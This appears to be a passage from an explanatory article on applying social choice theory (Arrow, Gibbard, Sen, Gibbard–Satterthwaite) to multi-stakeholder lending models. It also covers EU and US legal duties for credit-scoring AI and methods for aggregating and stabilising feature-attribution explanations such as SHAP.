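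In Arrow's terms, this approach gives up a complete collective ordering, since many pairs of policies remain unranked. Independence holds because whether one policy beats another on both numbers depends only on those two policies. Neither the lender nor the planner is a dictator. The bank doesn't need an exchange rate between its own utility and the planner's until somebody has to choose a point on the front.

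The planner's number still includes comparisons between groups of applicants. The egalitarian version compares how well off each group is, and it can conflict with what everyone wants. Suppose policy 1 gives the two groups utilities of 0.6 and 0.5, policy 2 gives both 0.3, and the lender also prefers policy 1. Policy 2 has the smaller gap, so policy 1 doesn't remove it from the front, even though the lender and both groups would be better off with policy 1. Hall and colleagues raise the same objection to the Gini index and other measures of inequality. The Rawlsian version avoids this conflict because an improvement for every group also raises the lowest utility.

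Gupta and colleagues, like Vineis and colleagues, chose the utilities themselves. They argue that the general shape of the trade-offs doesn't depend on the exact values, and the shape stayed much the same when they assumed that women gained more than men from a loan they repaid. But the figures of 98% and 75%, which are the ones a bank would care about, do depend on the values.

They also consider policies that leave some decisions to chance, so that an applicant near the cut-off has, say, a 60% probability of approval. Such policies often added better compromises under the egalitarian planner but few under the Rawlsian one. In an artificial lending example, they brought no improvement if a default cost the lender at least as much as a repaid loan earned, as is usual for banks.

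After seeing the front, the stakeholders still have to choose one policy from it. If three stakeholders rank three of its policies differently, their majority preferences can form a cycle, as they did for A, T and P.

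## One recommendation instead of a full ranking

The bank will adopt one model, and a loan officer needs one recommendation for each application. Neither has to know which option came second. Arrow's collective ordering condition, however, requires a complete ranking. Since the late 1960s, economists have studied whether weaker requirements are compatible with his other four conditions. Most of these weaker requirements allow a rule without a dictator, but they usually leave somebody with a veto.

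### Ties that need not carry over

In a ranking, if A ties with T and T ties with P, then A ties with P. Suppose the bank drops this requirement for ties but keeps it for strict preferences, so that if A is above T and T is above P, A is still above P. That is enough to find a best option. It is also enough to achieve Arrow's aim that a choice should not depend on the path to it. The economist Charles Plott imagined dividing a long list into batches, choosing from each batch and then choosing among the survivors. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, his 1973 analysis implies that the division into batches makes no difference if strict preferences are transitive, even if ties are not.

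One rule that meets the weaker demand ranks one option above another if every stakeholder strictly prefers it, and otherwise ties them. In the earlier counterexample to the three-way tie, the officer ranks the models A, T, P, the regulator T, A, P and the association A, P, T. Everyone prefers A to P, so the rule ranks A above P, while it ties A with T and T with P. Collective ordering rules out this combination, but the weaker demand allows it. The bank can discard P, leaving A and T. The rule also satisfies unrestricted domain, unanimity, independence and non-dictatorship.

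Amartya Sen pointed out this way around Arrow's theorem in 1969 and added that few people would find his rule attractive. Allan Gibbard showed the same year that the alternatives are not much better, in a paper first published in a journal in 2014. With three or more options, every rule that keeps the other conditions has an oligarchy. This is a group that gets x ranked above y whenever all its members strictly prefer x to y, and in which any one member with that preference can stop y from being ranked strictly above x. Gibbard called this a liberum veto oligarchy, after the old Polish parliament, in which a single deputy could block a law.

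The proof begins like Arrow's. A group with power over one pair still has power over every pair, and the members shared by two decisive groups still form a decisive group, because both arguments use only strict preferences. But Arrow's proof also splits a decisive group until one person remains, and that step fails here. It relies on A being above P whenever A is above T and T is at least as high as P. This no longer follows if T only ties with P, so the splitting can stop at a group of several people.

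Suppose it stops at the officer and the regulator, and that in some profile the result ranks T above A although the officer prefers A. Now suppose only P moves, so that the officer ranks the models A, P, T and the other two put P first.

- T is still above A, by independence.
- P is above T, by unanimity.
- P is therefore above A, although the officer prefers A to P.

The regulator and the association have overruled the officer, so together they are decisive. But the regulator is the only stakeholder in both decisive groups, so the regulator would have to be decisive alone. This contradicts the assumption that the splitting stopped at two people. The officer therefore has a veto, and by the same reasoning so does the regulator.

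An oligarchy can be hard to spot in a voting scheme. In an example from Bouyssou and colleagues, two of six voters have a weight of 0.4 each and the other four have 0.05 each. One option ranks above another if its supporters' weights add up to more than 0.7. The two voters with the largest weights can decide this together, since they have 0.8, and nothing passes without both of them, since the remaining five have at most 0.6. The four voters with the smallest weights therefore have no influence, although they hold a fifth of the total weight.

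To treat its stakeholders equally, the bank has to give all of them a veto, and the rule then rarely selects a single model. Three people can rank three models without ties in 216 ways. The rule keeps all three models in 102 of these cases, two in 90, and one in only 24, when everybody has the same favourite. A smaller oligarchy would select a single model more often, but if only the officer and the regulator held vetoes, the association's ranking could matter only when one of those two was indifferent.

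### Excluding only cycles

A bank that wants a best option on every list must at least require that strict preferences never form a cycle. With few options, a rule can meet this requirement without giving anyone a veto. Suppose the bank's compliance department joins the three stakeholders from the original majority cycle and, like the officer, ranks the models A, T, P. The rule ranks one model above another if at least three of the four stakeholders prefer it.

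| Comparison | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A or T | 3 to 1 | A above T |
| T or P | 3 to 1 | T above P |
| A or P | 2 to 2 | Tie |

A is the only model that no other model beats, so it is the bank's recommendation. The regulator prefers T to A but cannot block A. This rule also can never produce a cycle among three models. A cycle would need at least nine votes, three for each comparison. Each person's ranking can agree with at most two of the three comparisons, so four people supply at most eight votes.

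If a data science team builds a fourth model, Q, a cycle becomes possible even when each win requires three votes. A cycle through four comparisons needs 12 votes, and four people can supply three each. If their rankings are A, T, P, Q; T, P, Q, A; P, Q, A, T; and Q, A, T, P, then A beats T, T beats P, P beats Q and Q beats A, each by three to one. To rule this out, the bank would have to require all four votes, which would again give everyone a veto.

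If only cycles are excluded, the result can also depend again on the order in which the models are compared. When the bank considers all three models together in the example, only A remains. If it first compares A with T and then adds P, A and P tie.

Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 1972 that, with at least four stakeholders and three options, adding one further condition again gives someone a veto. The condition is that when two options tie and one stakeholder shifts in favour of one of them while nobody shifts against it, that option must pull ahead. The three-out-of-four rule violates this condition. If the association became indifferent between P and A, A would lead by two votes to one, but the two models would still tie. The condition is a sensible way to avoid ties, but a bank could do without it. Many clubs and parliaments require large majorities for important changes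 and accept that a narrow lead changes nothing. For a short list and a slightly larger panel, this seems the best alternative to a collective ordering.

A system could also report the size of each majority without giving a verdict. For the original cycle, it would report three two-thirds majorities, which is accurate but recommends nothing. Bouyssou and colleagues reviewed research on rules that produce collective preferences in degrees. These rules escape Arrow's theorem only if they tolerate such cycles. If the degrees must be consistent enough to identify a best option, the rule has to give the stakeholders very unequal power.

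### One winner every time

None of these rules has to name a single model. Suppose the bank wants a rule that picks exactly one winner for every list of rankings without ties, but doesn't need the other models ranked. Independence can't be applied as stated, because the rule doesn't compare the losing models. Eitan Muller and Mark Satterthwaite replaced it in 1977 with monotonicity, which requires that if model x wins, it still wins after stakeholders change their rankings, as long as no model has moved from below x to above x in anybody's ranking. Their theorem says that if there are at least three models and each of them can win, a monotonic rule always picks the same stakeholder's favourite.

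The original cycle shows how much monotonicity demands. Suppose the rule picks A there. The regulator, who ranks A last, now swaps T and P:

| | Officer | Regulator | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | P | P |
| Second | T | T | A |
| Third | P | A | T |

No option has moved past A in anyone's ranking, so A must still win, although two of the three stakeholders now rank P first. The same problem arises if the bank picks T from the cycle, because the association could then swap P and A, or if it picks P, because the officer could swap A and T. Whichever option the bank picks, one stakeholder's favourite can win even when the other two share a different favourite. The rest of the proof extends that stakeholder's power to every profile.

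Gibbard in 1973 and Satterthwaite in 1975 had already reached the same conclusion from a different condition, that no stakeholder can gain by submitting a false ranking. If at least three options can win, only a dictatorial rule meets this condition. The two theorems are closely related because any rule that meets the condition is also monotonic. To see this, suppose that x wins, that the regulator changes its ranking without letting anything pass x, and that y now wins. If the regulator originally preferred y to x, it could have gained by submitting the new ranking when the old one was true. If it originally preferred x, it still does, and it can gain by submitting the old ranking when the new one is true.

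In a simple ballot, for example, each stakeholder names one model, the model with the most votes wins, and the officer's choice prevails if all three differ. Boards and juries often give the chairperson such a casting vote. With the preferences from the original cycle and honest voting, each model gets one vote and the officer's casting vote makes A the winner. If the regulator, who ranks A last, names P instead of T, P wins by two votes to one and the regulator is better off. The casting vote then harms the officer, who ends up with P, her last choice, and cannot prevent this by voting differently.

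The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only that some profile offers an opportunity for strategic voting. To use it, the regulator has to know or guess how the others will vote, and under some rules, such as Copeland's in McComb and colleagues' simulation, the opportunities are rare. The median rule avoids the problem when preferences are single-peaked. A lottery that picks one stakeholder at random and adopts that stakeholder's favourite also avoids it, but a bank would have trouble explaining to thousands of applicants that it had chosen its lending model by lottery.

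### The person who breaks the tie

Unlike an election, a decision support system can return several options and leave the choice to a person. If every stakeholder has a veto, all the pairs in the original cycle are tied, because the three stakeholders disagree about each one. The system then presents A, T and P as equally good, and the user picks one.

The software then satisfies non-dictatorship, but the whole procedure may not if the officer makes the final choice. A model drops out only if everyone, including her, prefers some other model to it, so her favourite never drops out. She can therefore always adopt it, whatever the other two rankings are. The software and the officer together form a dictatorship in Gibbard and Satterthwaite's sense, with the officer as dictator.

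This changes if a branch manager who has submitted no ranking makes the choice. When all three stakeholders put A first, only A remains and the manager has to accept it. The manager is therefore not a dictator, so a stakeholder must sometimes be able to gain by submitting a false ranking. Suppose the manager's order is P, A, T, the regulator and the association both rank the models T, P, A, and the officer ranks them A, P, T. No model drops out, and the manager adopts P. If the officer instead claims to prefer T to P, all three submitted rankings place T above P, and the software removes P. The manager then adopts A, the officer's favourite.

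The stakeholders' vetoes are also limited to the ranking. The regulator can stop the software from ranking A above T, but this does not stop anyone from adopting A. A veto over adoption would be a different rule and would need a fallback for when the stakeholders block every option. The usual fallback is to change nothing, which favours whoever prefers the current system. If the bank were already using A, the officer could keep it indefinitely by rejecting every replacement.

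There is a reasonable case for leaving the last step to a person. Arrow's conditions apply to a fixed rule that uses only rankings, whereas a manager can ask the association how strongly it objects to T, consider facts that the rankings leave out, and give reasons that others can challenge. This case is convincing only if the manager answers to the stakeholders for the choice. It is much weaker when the manager is one of the stakeholders, and in both cases the stakeholders have not agreed on the output.

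The opposite danger is that users simply accept what the system recommends, a habit Tajouri and Tsoukiàs described. If the screen lists tied models alphabetically, a hurried user will adopt A, and the programmer who chose alphabetical order will have unknowingly made the choice. A system that returns ties should at least show who prefers which model, so the user can see there is a choice to make.

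### Final say over one pair

Some stakeholders may claim more than a vote. For example, an applicant could say that she alone should decide what happens to her personal data. In 1970, Sen proved that such claims can conflict with unanimity, even if each person has the final say over only one pair of options.

His example concerns one copy of D. H. Lawrence's novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, which many people considered obscene. A prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let a lewd acquaintance enjoy it. The lewd man would most like the prude to have to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

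| | Prude | Lewd man |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it |
| Second | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it |
| Third | The lewd man reads it | Nobody reads it |

In a liberal society, each man decides what he reads. The prude uses his final say to put "nobody" above "the prude", and the lewd man uses his to put "the lewd man" above "nobody". But both men prefer "the prude" to "the lewd man", so respecting unanimity completes a cycle in which every option loses to another. Sen proved that this can happen under any rule that has an unrestricted domain, respects unanimity and gives at least two people the final say over one pair each. His theorem doesn't depend on independence or a complete ranking, so it also applies to a system that needs only one recommendation.

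Explanations can produce the same conflict. Suppose a bank refuses a loan and sends the applicant a letter explaining the refusal in terms of her income and debts. The applicants' association offers to check whether the decision was fair. It needs either the letter or the bank's scoring formula, and will accept only one. The bank would prefer to disclose nothing, but it would rather show the association its formula in confidence than see the letter become a news story about a named customer. The applicant wants the decision checked and would prefer to keep her finances private, but she would hand over the letter if there were no other way.

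| | Bank | Applicant |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing | The formula |
| Second | The formula | The letter |
| Third | The letter | Nothing |

If the bank has the final say over its formula, "nothing" ranks above "the formula". If the applicant has the final say over her letter, "the letter" ranks above "nothing". Yet both prefer "the formula" to "the letter". When each uses its own right, the bank keeps the formula secret, the applicant hands over the letter, and both are less happy than they would have been with "the formula".

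The bank could agree to show the formula if the applicant keeps the letter to herself. Sen doubted that such deals solve the problem in his example, where somebody would have to check that the prude was reading. A confidentiality agreement is easier to enforce. But a bank can also use such agreements to hide discrimination against the people it refuses, so there may be good reasons not to let the parties trade these rights.

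The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that rights do not belong in a collective ranking. People exercise their rights, which removes some options, and society chooses among those that remain. Once the bank has kept its formula secret, nobody needs to rank the formula against the letter, and the contradiction disappears, but both parties would still prefer a different outcome. Even so, Nozick's view describes fairly well how a designer should treat the law.

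### What the law settles in advance

A legal duty can affect a collective choice in three ways. It can give somebody a veto over a result, or a right to something whatever the result is, or it can limit the options before anyone ranks them. The main duties for a lender that uses software divide as follows:

| Provision | How it works | Does it apply in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| US credit law: reasons for a refusal | Right of the applicant | Yes |
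| GDPR, Article 22: automated decisions | Limit, with a right to human review in some exceptions | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 13: information for the organisation using the system | Limit on design | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14: human oversight | Limit on design that gives staff a veto | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86: explanation of a decision | Right of the affected person | Unclear |

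The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require a lender that refuses an application to state the specific principal reasons, or to tell the applicant that she may ask for them. Saying that she did not reach the qualifying score is not enough. Under the official commentary, the lender should name the actual reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to repayment. The applicant cannot use this right to overturn the refusal. But the requirement restricts the choice of model, because a lender that cannot identify the main reasons for a model's refusals cannot lawfully rely on that model, even if all the stakeholders rank it first.

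The same Act forbids lenders from treating applicants differently because of their sex or race, among other grounds. If the two groups in the loan example were men and women, and the bank built P and T by giving them separate cut-offs, both models would ordinarily be unlawful. Only A would remain, so there would be no majority cycle. If the bank held the vote before excluding unlawful models, the winner could be one it was not allowed to use.

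Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, is worded as a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice read this as a prohibition that holds even if the person concerned never invokes it, so it limits the options. The prohibition has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, an applicant can obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the decision, but she cannot dictate the outcome.

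In the SCHUFA case, a bank, not the credit agency, had formally refused the loan, but the court held that the agency's automated score could itself be the decision if the lender drew strongly on it. An officer who approves whatever the software recommends therefore does not take a system outside Article 22. Under the court's 2025 judgment on the right to an intelligible account, a company that pleads trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests to decide what to disclose. In the example of the letter and the formula, the bank would lose its final say, though the applicant would not necessarily see the formula.

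The AI Act imposes duties on the provider, which supplies a system, and on the deployer, which uses it. Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a deployer can interpret the output, and to supply instructions. This informs the bank but gives the applicant nothing directly. Article 14 comes closest to a veto. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended text, the people who oversee a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation. The design must also help them stay aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much. Stakeholders could still vote on which model a bank adopts, but the bank could not make that model's recommendation binding on its staff in every case.

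The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which identifies people by features such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Like the members of Gibbard's oligarchy, they can approve the action together, and either can block it. The resulting indecision is deliberate, because the law treats a wrong identification as worse than a missed one.

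Both articles were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was the lack of technical standards. Only one of the harmonised standards had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

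The European Commission's *Article 86* gives a person the right to have the deployer explain the main elements of a decision, and the part a high-risk system played in it, when the decision is based on the system's output and seriously affects her. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it. The GDPR already covers decisions that the software in effect makes alone, so Article 86 will probably be used mainly when a loan officer actually decides with the software's help.

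Whether an applicant can rely on Article 86 today is uncertain. The amending regulation did not postpone it, so on paper it has applied since the Act's general starting date, 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify the systems in Annex III as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The more natural reading is that no system in Annex III counts as high-risk until then, though one could argue that Article 86 already applies because it refers to the Annex III list directly.

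Under the European Union's amended transitional rule, the Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the starting date only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. So a private bank that installs a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and never redesigns it might never owe its applicants an explanation under Article 86.

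## Combining explanations

Nakao and Yokota want stakeholders to agree on explanations as well as on decisions. This takes less merging than it seems to, because a bank can explain the same decision differently to the officer, the applicant and the regulator. But the bank can adopt only one lending model at a time, and every explanation describes that model, so it still has to decide which numbers to base the explanations on.

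### Separate explanations for separate readers

Nakao and colleagues held separate workshops at the Italian bank, two with the loan officers and two with the data scientists. Both groups asked how the software had arrived at its figures. The officers had trouble with terms such as "target" (the outcome that a model predicts). The data scientists wanted a range of fairness metrics and a clear distinction between facts about the model and facts about the data.

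The researchers then built one adaptable interface for both professions. Data scientists could choose among five fairness metrics, while officers saw only the difference in approval rates and got extra help with the terminology. Eight officers and nine data scientists tried the interface, and their ratings of its usefulness did not differ significantly, though a test this small could have detected only a large difference. Five of the eight officers still misunderstood "target". *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (2022) describes similar workshops with 12 people in the US, the UK and Japan who had applied for loans. The participants judged sample decisions by their own criteria and said what else they would have needed to know.

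Tailoring can also cause disagreements. Suppose the bank from the constructed example adopts model P and gives its staff this interface. The officer sees no gap, because P approves 48% of each group. A data scientist who selects equal opportunity sees a ten-point gap in approval rates among the people who would repay. Both figures are correct, but each colleague could easily conclude that the other is wrong about P. Each screen should therefore show which fairness criterion its figure measures.

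Separate explanations must all be true of the same model and must not contradict each other. Musicco and colleagues checked every text against one fixed set of SHAP values to ensure it was true of the model. The explanations can still differ widely. In the earlier example, the applicant's letter could be limited to her income and short credit history, but it could not cite her savings as a factor against her, because they had raised her predicted chance of repaying.

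Contradictions are harder to recognise when the explanations answer different questions. An applicant may read in one explanation that income was the largest factor, and in another that closing a credit card would have got her the loan. Both can be true, because the first describes what moved her prediction away from the average and the second describes a change that would move it past the cut-off. The bank can check the second by running the model on the changed application.

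### Explaining a recommendation to a group

A group may also want one shared explanation to help its members accept a result that is not everyone's favourite. Barile, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating explainable social choice-based aggregation strategies for group recommendation*, tested whether such explanations work.

In the first experiment, 399 people read about four friends who had each rated three restaurants. Each participant saw one recommendation, produced by one of five aggregation rules, with a short explanation of the rule, a detailed one, or none. They then judged whether the recommendation was fair, whether the friends would agree on it and whether they would be satisfied. Their judgments differed by rule, and "most pleasure", which picks the restaurant with the highest rating from any one person, did worst on all three questions. The explanations had no detectable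 effect on any of the judgments.

The researchers suspected that the task had been too easy, so the second experiment gave 288 people harder cases, with five friends and ten restaurants. Some groups agreed, some had two camps, some had a lone dissenter and some disagreed about nearly everything. The explanations again had no detectable effect. Their influence on perceived fairness may have depended on the kind of group (p = 0.005), but this result missed the threshold of 0.003, which the researchers had set because they were testing 15 hypotheses.

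A 2019 study found that explanations did help, but, as Barile and colleagues point out, it asked people to rate the explanation, so their opinion of the rule could have influenced their answers. The two newer experiments have a different weakness. Their participants were outsiders who could see everybody's ratings and could often work out for themselves why the system had picked a restaurant. A refused applicant cannot see such ratings and has much more at stake. Still, a bank should not rely on a good explanation to make an unpopular rule acceptable.

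Barile and colleagues cite Arrow's theorem as a reason to expect that no rule will do best in every situation, but the theorem does not compare how well rules perform. Their own data are better evidence for the claim, since "most pleasure" was among the best rules for groups that agreed and the worst for groups with a lone dissenter.

### Explanations that keep preferences private

When a result combines several parties' preferences, explaining it to one of them may reveal what another wanted. In *Explanation in Multi-Stakeholder Recommendation for Enterprise Decision Support Systems*, Cornacchia, Donini and colleagues discuss shops whose software weighs the customer's tastes against the seller's priorities. Suppose a customer likes two phones equally, but the software ranks one far above the other because the seller wants to clear its stock. If she asks why the software did not recommend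 the other phone, the only honest answer reveals the seller's strategy.

They therefore recommend counterfactual explanations that refer only to the reader's own choices. The customer learns what the software would have recommended if she had preferred a different phone, and the seller learns how another strategy would have changed the recommendation. In lending, the applicant would learn that lower monthly debts would have led to approval, and the bank would learn what would have happened if it had given less weight to default risk.

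Such explanations can reveal the other side's preferences, although Cornacchia and colleagues say they never do. A counterfactual states what the software would do with a different profile, and that depends on both sides' preferences. A customer who collects enough counterfactuals, including one in which she likes both phones equally, can work out which phone the seller favours. The paper contains no experiment showing how many she needs.

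Some stakeholders also have a stronger claim to privacy than others. An applicant has good reason to keep her finances from other stakeholders. A bank that refuses small loans because they earn it too little has a much weaker claim to hide that reason from the person it refuses, who may have a legal right to know it.

### Attribution methods as voters

Most of these texts rely on attributions, and different methods can give different attributions for the same prediction. Besides SHAP, common methods include LIME and Anchor. LIME makes small changes to the application and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. Anchor looks for a rule, such as an income below a certain level and a credit history under two years, that nearly always leads to the same prediction. To avoid relying on one method, researchers have treated the methods as voters and the model's inputs, or features, as alternatives.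 With three or more features, Arrow's theorem applies to every rule for combining the methods' rankings.

But the conditions matter to different degrees here. A bank that always uses SHAP makes it a dictator in Arrow's sense, but the other methods have no interests that this could harm. Unrestricted domain is more reasonable than it was for a single choice of model, because the bank explains thousands of applications and each one produces a new profile. Still, the methods should not disagree in every conceivable way, since they all describe the same model.

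Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, gave an early general treatment. They look for the explanation with the smallest total distance from the separate ones, so the result depends on the distance measure. Squared differences give the mean for each feature, and absolute differences give the median. Counting the pairs of features that appear in opposite order gives the Kemeny ranking.

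Suppose three methods each explain the earlier applicant's 15-point shortfall from the average chance of repaying:

| | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −12 | −7 | −7 | −8.7 | −7 |
| Credit history | −8 | −9 | −8 | −8.3 | −8 |
| Savings | +5 | +1 | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| Total | −15 | −15 | −15 | −15 | −14 |

The mean puts income first because method 1 gives it such a large number. The median and the Kemeny ranking put credit history first, as two of the three methods do. However, the means, unlike the medians, still add up to the shortfall.

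Averaging explanations can produce one that is more complex than the originals, as Bhatt and colleagues illustrate with two features. One method attributes everything to the first feature and the other attributes everything to the second. Each explanation is as simple as possible, but their average divides the credit equally, which is as complex as a two-feature explanation can be. To address this, they start from each explanation and move towards the average only as long as each step makes the result simpler.

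They also prove that the mean's error is no larger than the average error of the separate methods, and conclude that combining explanations beats relying on one. The proof doesn't establish this, because if one method is accurate and two are poor, the mean can be much worse than the accurate one. However, the bank doesn't know which method is accurate.

### Combining ranks, and when numbers can be added

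*Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo, 2025) treats the explanation methods SHAP, LIME and Anchor as voters with unequal weights. For each application, it scores their explanations on complexity, faithfulness (whether changing an important feature changes the prediction) and stability (whether the ranking survives noise in the data). The TOPSIS formula then gives more weight to a method whose scores are close to the best on the list and far from the worst. Each method gives a feature 1 point for first place, 1/4 for second and 1/9 for third, multiplied by the method's weight.

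On ten applications from a German credit dataset, the average places among the four explanations were as follows, with 1 the best:

| | Complexity | Stability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| SHAP | 3.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| LIME | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

The combined ranking is never the worst here, which was the main aim, but it tied for last in faithfulness on another credit dataset. SHAP beats it on two of the three criteria in the table, so the main reason to combine explanations is complexity.

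The complexity criterion is a poor guide to how easy an explanation is to read. Its formula uses only the places that the features occupy in a ranking. Without ties, any two rankings of the same features contain the same places and get the same score, so only ties can produce a difference. This also weakens the finding that points work better than pairwise majority voting, since voting fell behind most clearly on complexity.

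The method violates Arrow's independence condition in two ways. First, as in the Borda count, the points two features receive depend on how the other features rank. Second, TOPSIS measures each explanation method against the best and worst on the list, so adding a fourth can change the relative weights of the first three.

These three methods are hard to combine in any other way, because their scores measure different things. SHAP values are shares of the prediction. Anchor produces a rule without numbers, so Chatterjee and colleagues score each feature by the proportion of cases that fall outside the rule's range for it. If the income condition excludes 70% of applicants, income scores 0.7. The data provide no way to convert this score into a SHAP value.

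Attributions share a unit when they all come from SHAP, the models all predict the same probability, and each calculation uses the same kind of baseline. If the bank then ranks features by the average size of their attributions, the ranking satisfies all five of Arrow's conditions, restated for scores. This doesn't require comparing one person's satisfaction with another's, because the attributions measure changes in a prediction. Averaging the signed numbers instead could understate a feature's importance, since +10 in one list and −10 in another average to zero.

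### Several sufficient reasons

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that guarantees the decision, whatever the values of the other features. One decision can have several explanations. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender that approves anyone who is over 20 and borrowing for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than 50,000 in the bank. An applicant who meets every condition has three explanations: age and purpose together, credit score alone, and bank balance alone. If she sees only the first, she can't tell whether her credit score mattered.

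Biradar and colleagues combine all the explanations into one score per feature. They consider three formulas:

- The Holler–Packel index counts the explanations that contain the feature.
- The Deegan–Packel index also counts them, but an explanation with two features adds only 1/2 to each, one with three adds 1/3, and so on.
- The responsibility index is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains the feature.

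In the example, all four features get 1 under Holler–Packel. Deegan–Packel and responsibility give 1 to credit score and bank balance but 1/2 to age and purpose, since neither age nor purpose is enough alone. These two formulas can also differ from each other. Suppose a lender requires a high income plus either savings or a guarantor, and the applicant has all three. Income appears in both explanations, so Deegan–Packel gives 1 to income and 1/2 each to savings and the guarantor, while responsibility gives 1/2 to all three.

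Each formula is the only one that satisfies a particular list of axioms. All three ignore how features are labelled and give zero to a feature that appears in no explanation. Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel also share an axiom that a feature's score cannot fall if it keeps all its explanations and gains more. Their axioms differ only in what the scores must add up to, which is the number of explanations for Deegan–Packel and the total number of appearances for Holler–Packel. These totals nearly restate the formulas, so the axioms clarify the choice between the two but give little reason to prefer either.

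In voting terms, each explanation is a ballot that approves the features it contains. Holler–Packel counts these approvals, which respects independence because the ranking of two features depends only on which ballots include each of them. Deegan–Packel violates independence because it splits each explanation's point equally among its features, so age gets only half a point when the explanation also needs purpose. This seems a good reason to violate independence. The practical obstacle is that finding abductive explanations is very slow for most kinds of model.

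### An impossibility for correlated features

So far the model has stayed the same while the explanations varied. Banks also retrain their models, and the reasons can then change even if the predictions barely do. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a limit on any ranking of features that is meant to outlast retraining. They ask for three properties:

- Faithful: if a model relies more on one feature than on another, the ranking puts the first above the second.
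- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training could produce.
- Complete: the ranking puts one feature of every pair above the other, without ties.

Suppose the bank trains a model twice on the same data, changing only the random choices made during training. Its features include income and the debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. The first model relies on income for 12 points and on the ratio for 3. The second relies on income for 4 and on the ratio for 11. Suppose also that some ranking has all three properties.

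1. By completeness, it puts either income above debts or debts above income. Say it puts income first.
2. By stability, it also puts income first for the second model.
3. By faithfulness, it must put debts first for the second model, which is a contradiction.

If the ranking puts debts first, it contradicts the first model. The proof needs only two models that order a pair of features in opposite ways. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. They also checked the proof by computer.

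Correlated features make such pairs of models likely. Gradient boosting, a common method for credit data, builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. If the first tree happens to use income, it captures much of the information that income shares with debts, so later trees gain less from using debts. In theory, with a correlation of 0.9, the feature used first ends up about 5.3 times as important as the other. In simulations, the trees used it only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often, depending on their size.

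The finding that no ranking can have all three properties applies only to features that are correlated and also similar enough in importance for chance to decide their order. The paper's subtitle mentions only the correlation ("under collinearity"). In a simulation where the correlated features had unequal effects on the outcome, their order never changed, even at a correlation of 0.95.

### How often the order changes

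Caraker and colleagues measured how common this is by training 20 boosted models on each of 77 public datasets and ranking the features by their average SHAP values. They called a dataset unstable if at least one correlated pair of features changed order in more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20). Of the 77 datasets, 71 had correlated pairs and 52 (68%) were unstable. The unstable share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest.

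These figures do not support the paper's opening claim that the most important feature changes in 68% of datasets. A single unstable pair near the bottom of the ranking is enough for a dataset to count as unstable. Caraker and colleagues also call 68% a conservative estimate because 20 models can miss a pair that is truly unstable, but the opposite error is possible too. By their calculation, a pair that truly changes order in only 5% of models has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold. If 20 such pairs vary independently, the chance that at least one crosses it is about 79%. This may partly explain why large datasets almost always counted as unstable.

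In a widely used breast cancer dataset, the perimeter and area of cell nuclei swapped order of importance in 48% of 50 models. If a bank's features swapped in the same way, it could name income as the main reason for a refusal in January and debts in February, after retraining its model on the same records. An auditor checking whether a model relies more on postcode than on income could also get a different answer after each retraining.

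### Averaging over models and accepting ties

Caraker and colleagues propose training at least 25 models, averaging their SHAP values and accepting ties between features that the average cannot separate. In simulated data, pairs of correlated features changed order 16 to 19% of the time with single models and 3 to 4% of the time with averages of 25. Recalculating one model's explanation on different samples of data did not help, because the variation comes from training.

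Twenty-five is not always enough. If the average gap in importance between two features is Δ and the gap varies between models with a standard deviation of σ, an average that puts them in the wrong order at most 5% of the time needs about

M = 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

models. With a gap of 2 points and a standard deviation of 4, 11 models suffice. With a gap of half a point, it takes 174. The two measurements of cell nuclei still changed order 30% of the time with 25 models.

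When two features matter exactly equally, separate averages would order them at random however many models were used, so the method has to allow ties. Caraker and colleagues suggest a statistical test that divides the average gap by σ/√M, where σ is the standard deviation and M is the number of models, and reports a tie if the result is below 1.96. With 25 models and a standard deviation of 4, the test reports a tie for a gap of 1 point (1.25) but not for a gap of 2 points (2.5). As with the ties discussed earlier, feature A can tie with B, and B with C, without A tying with C.

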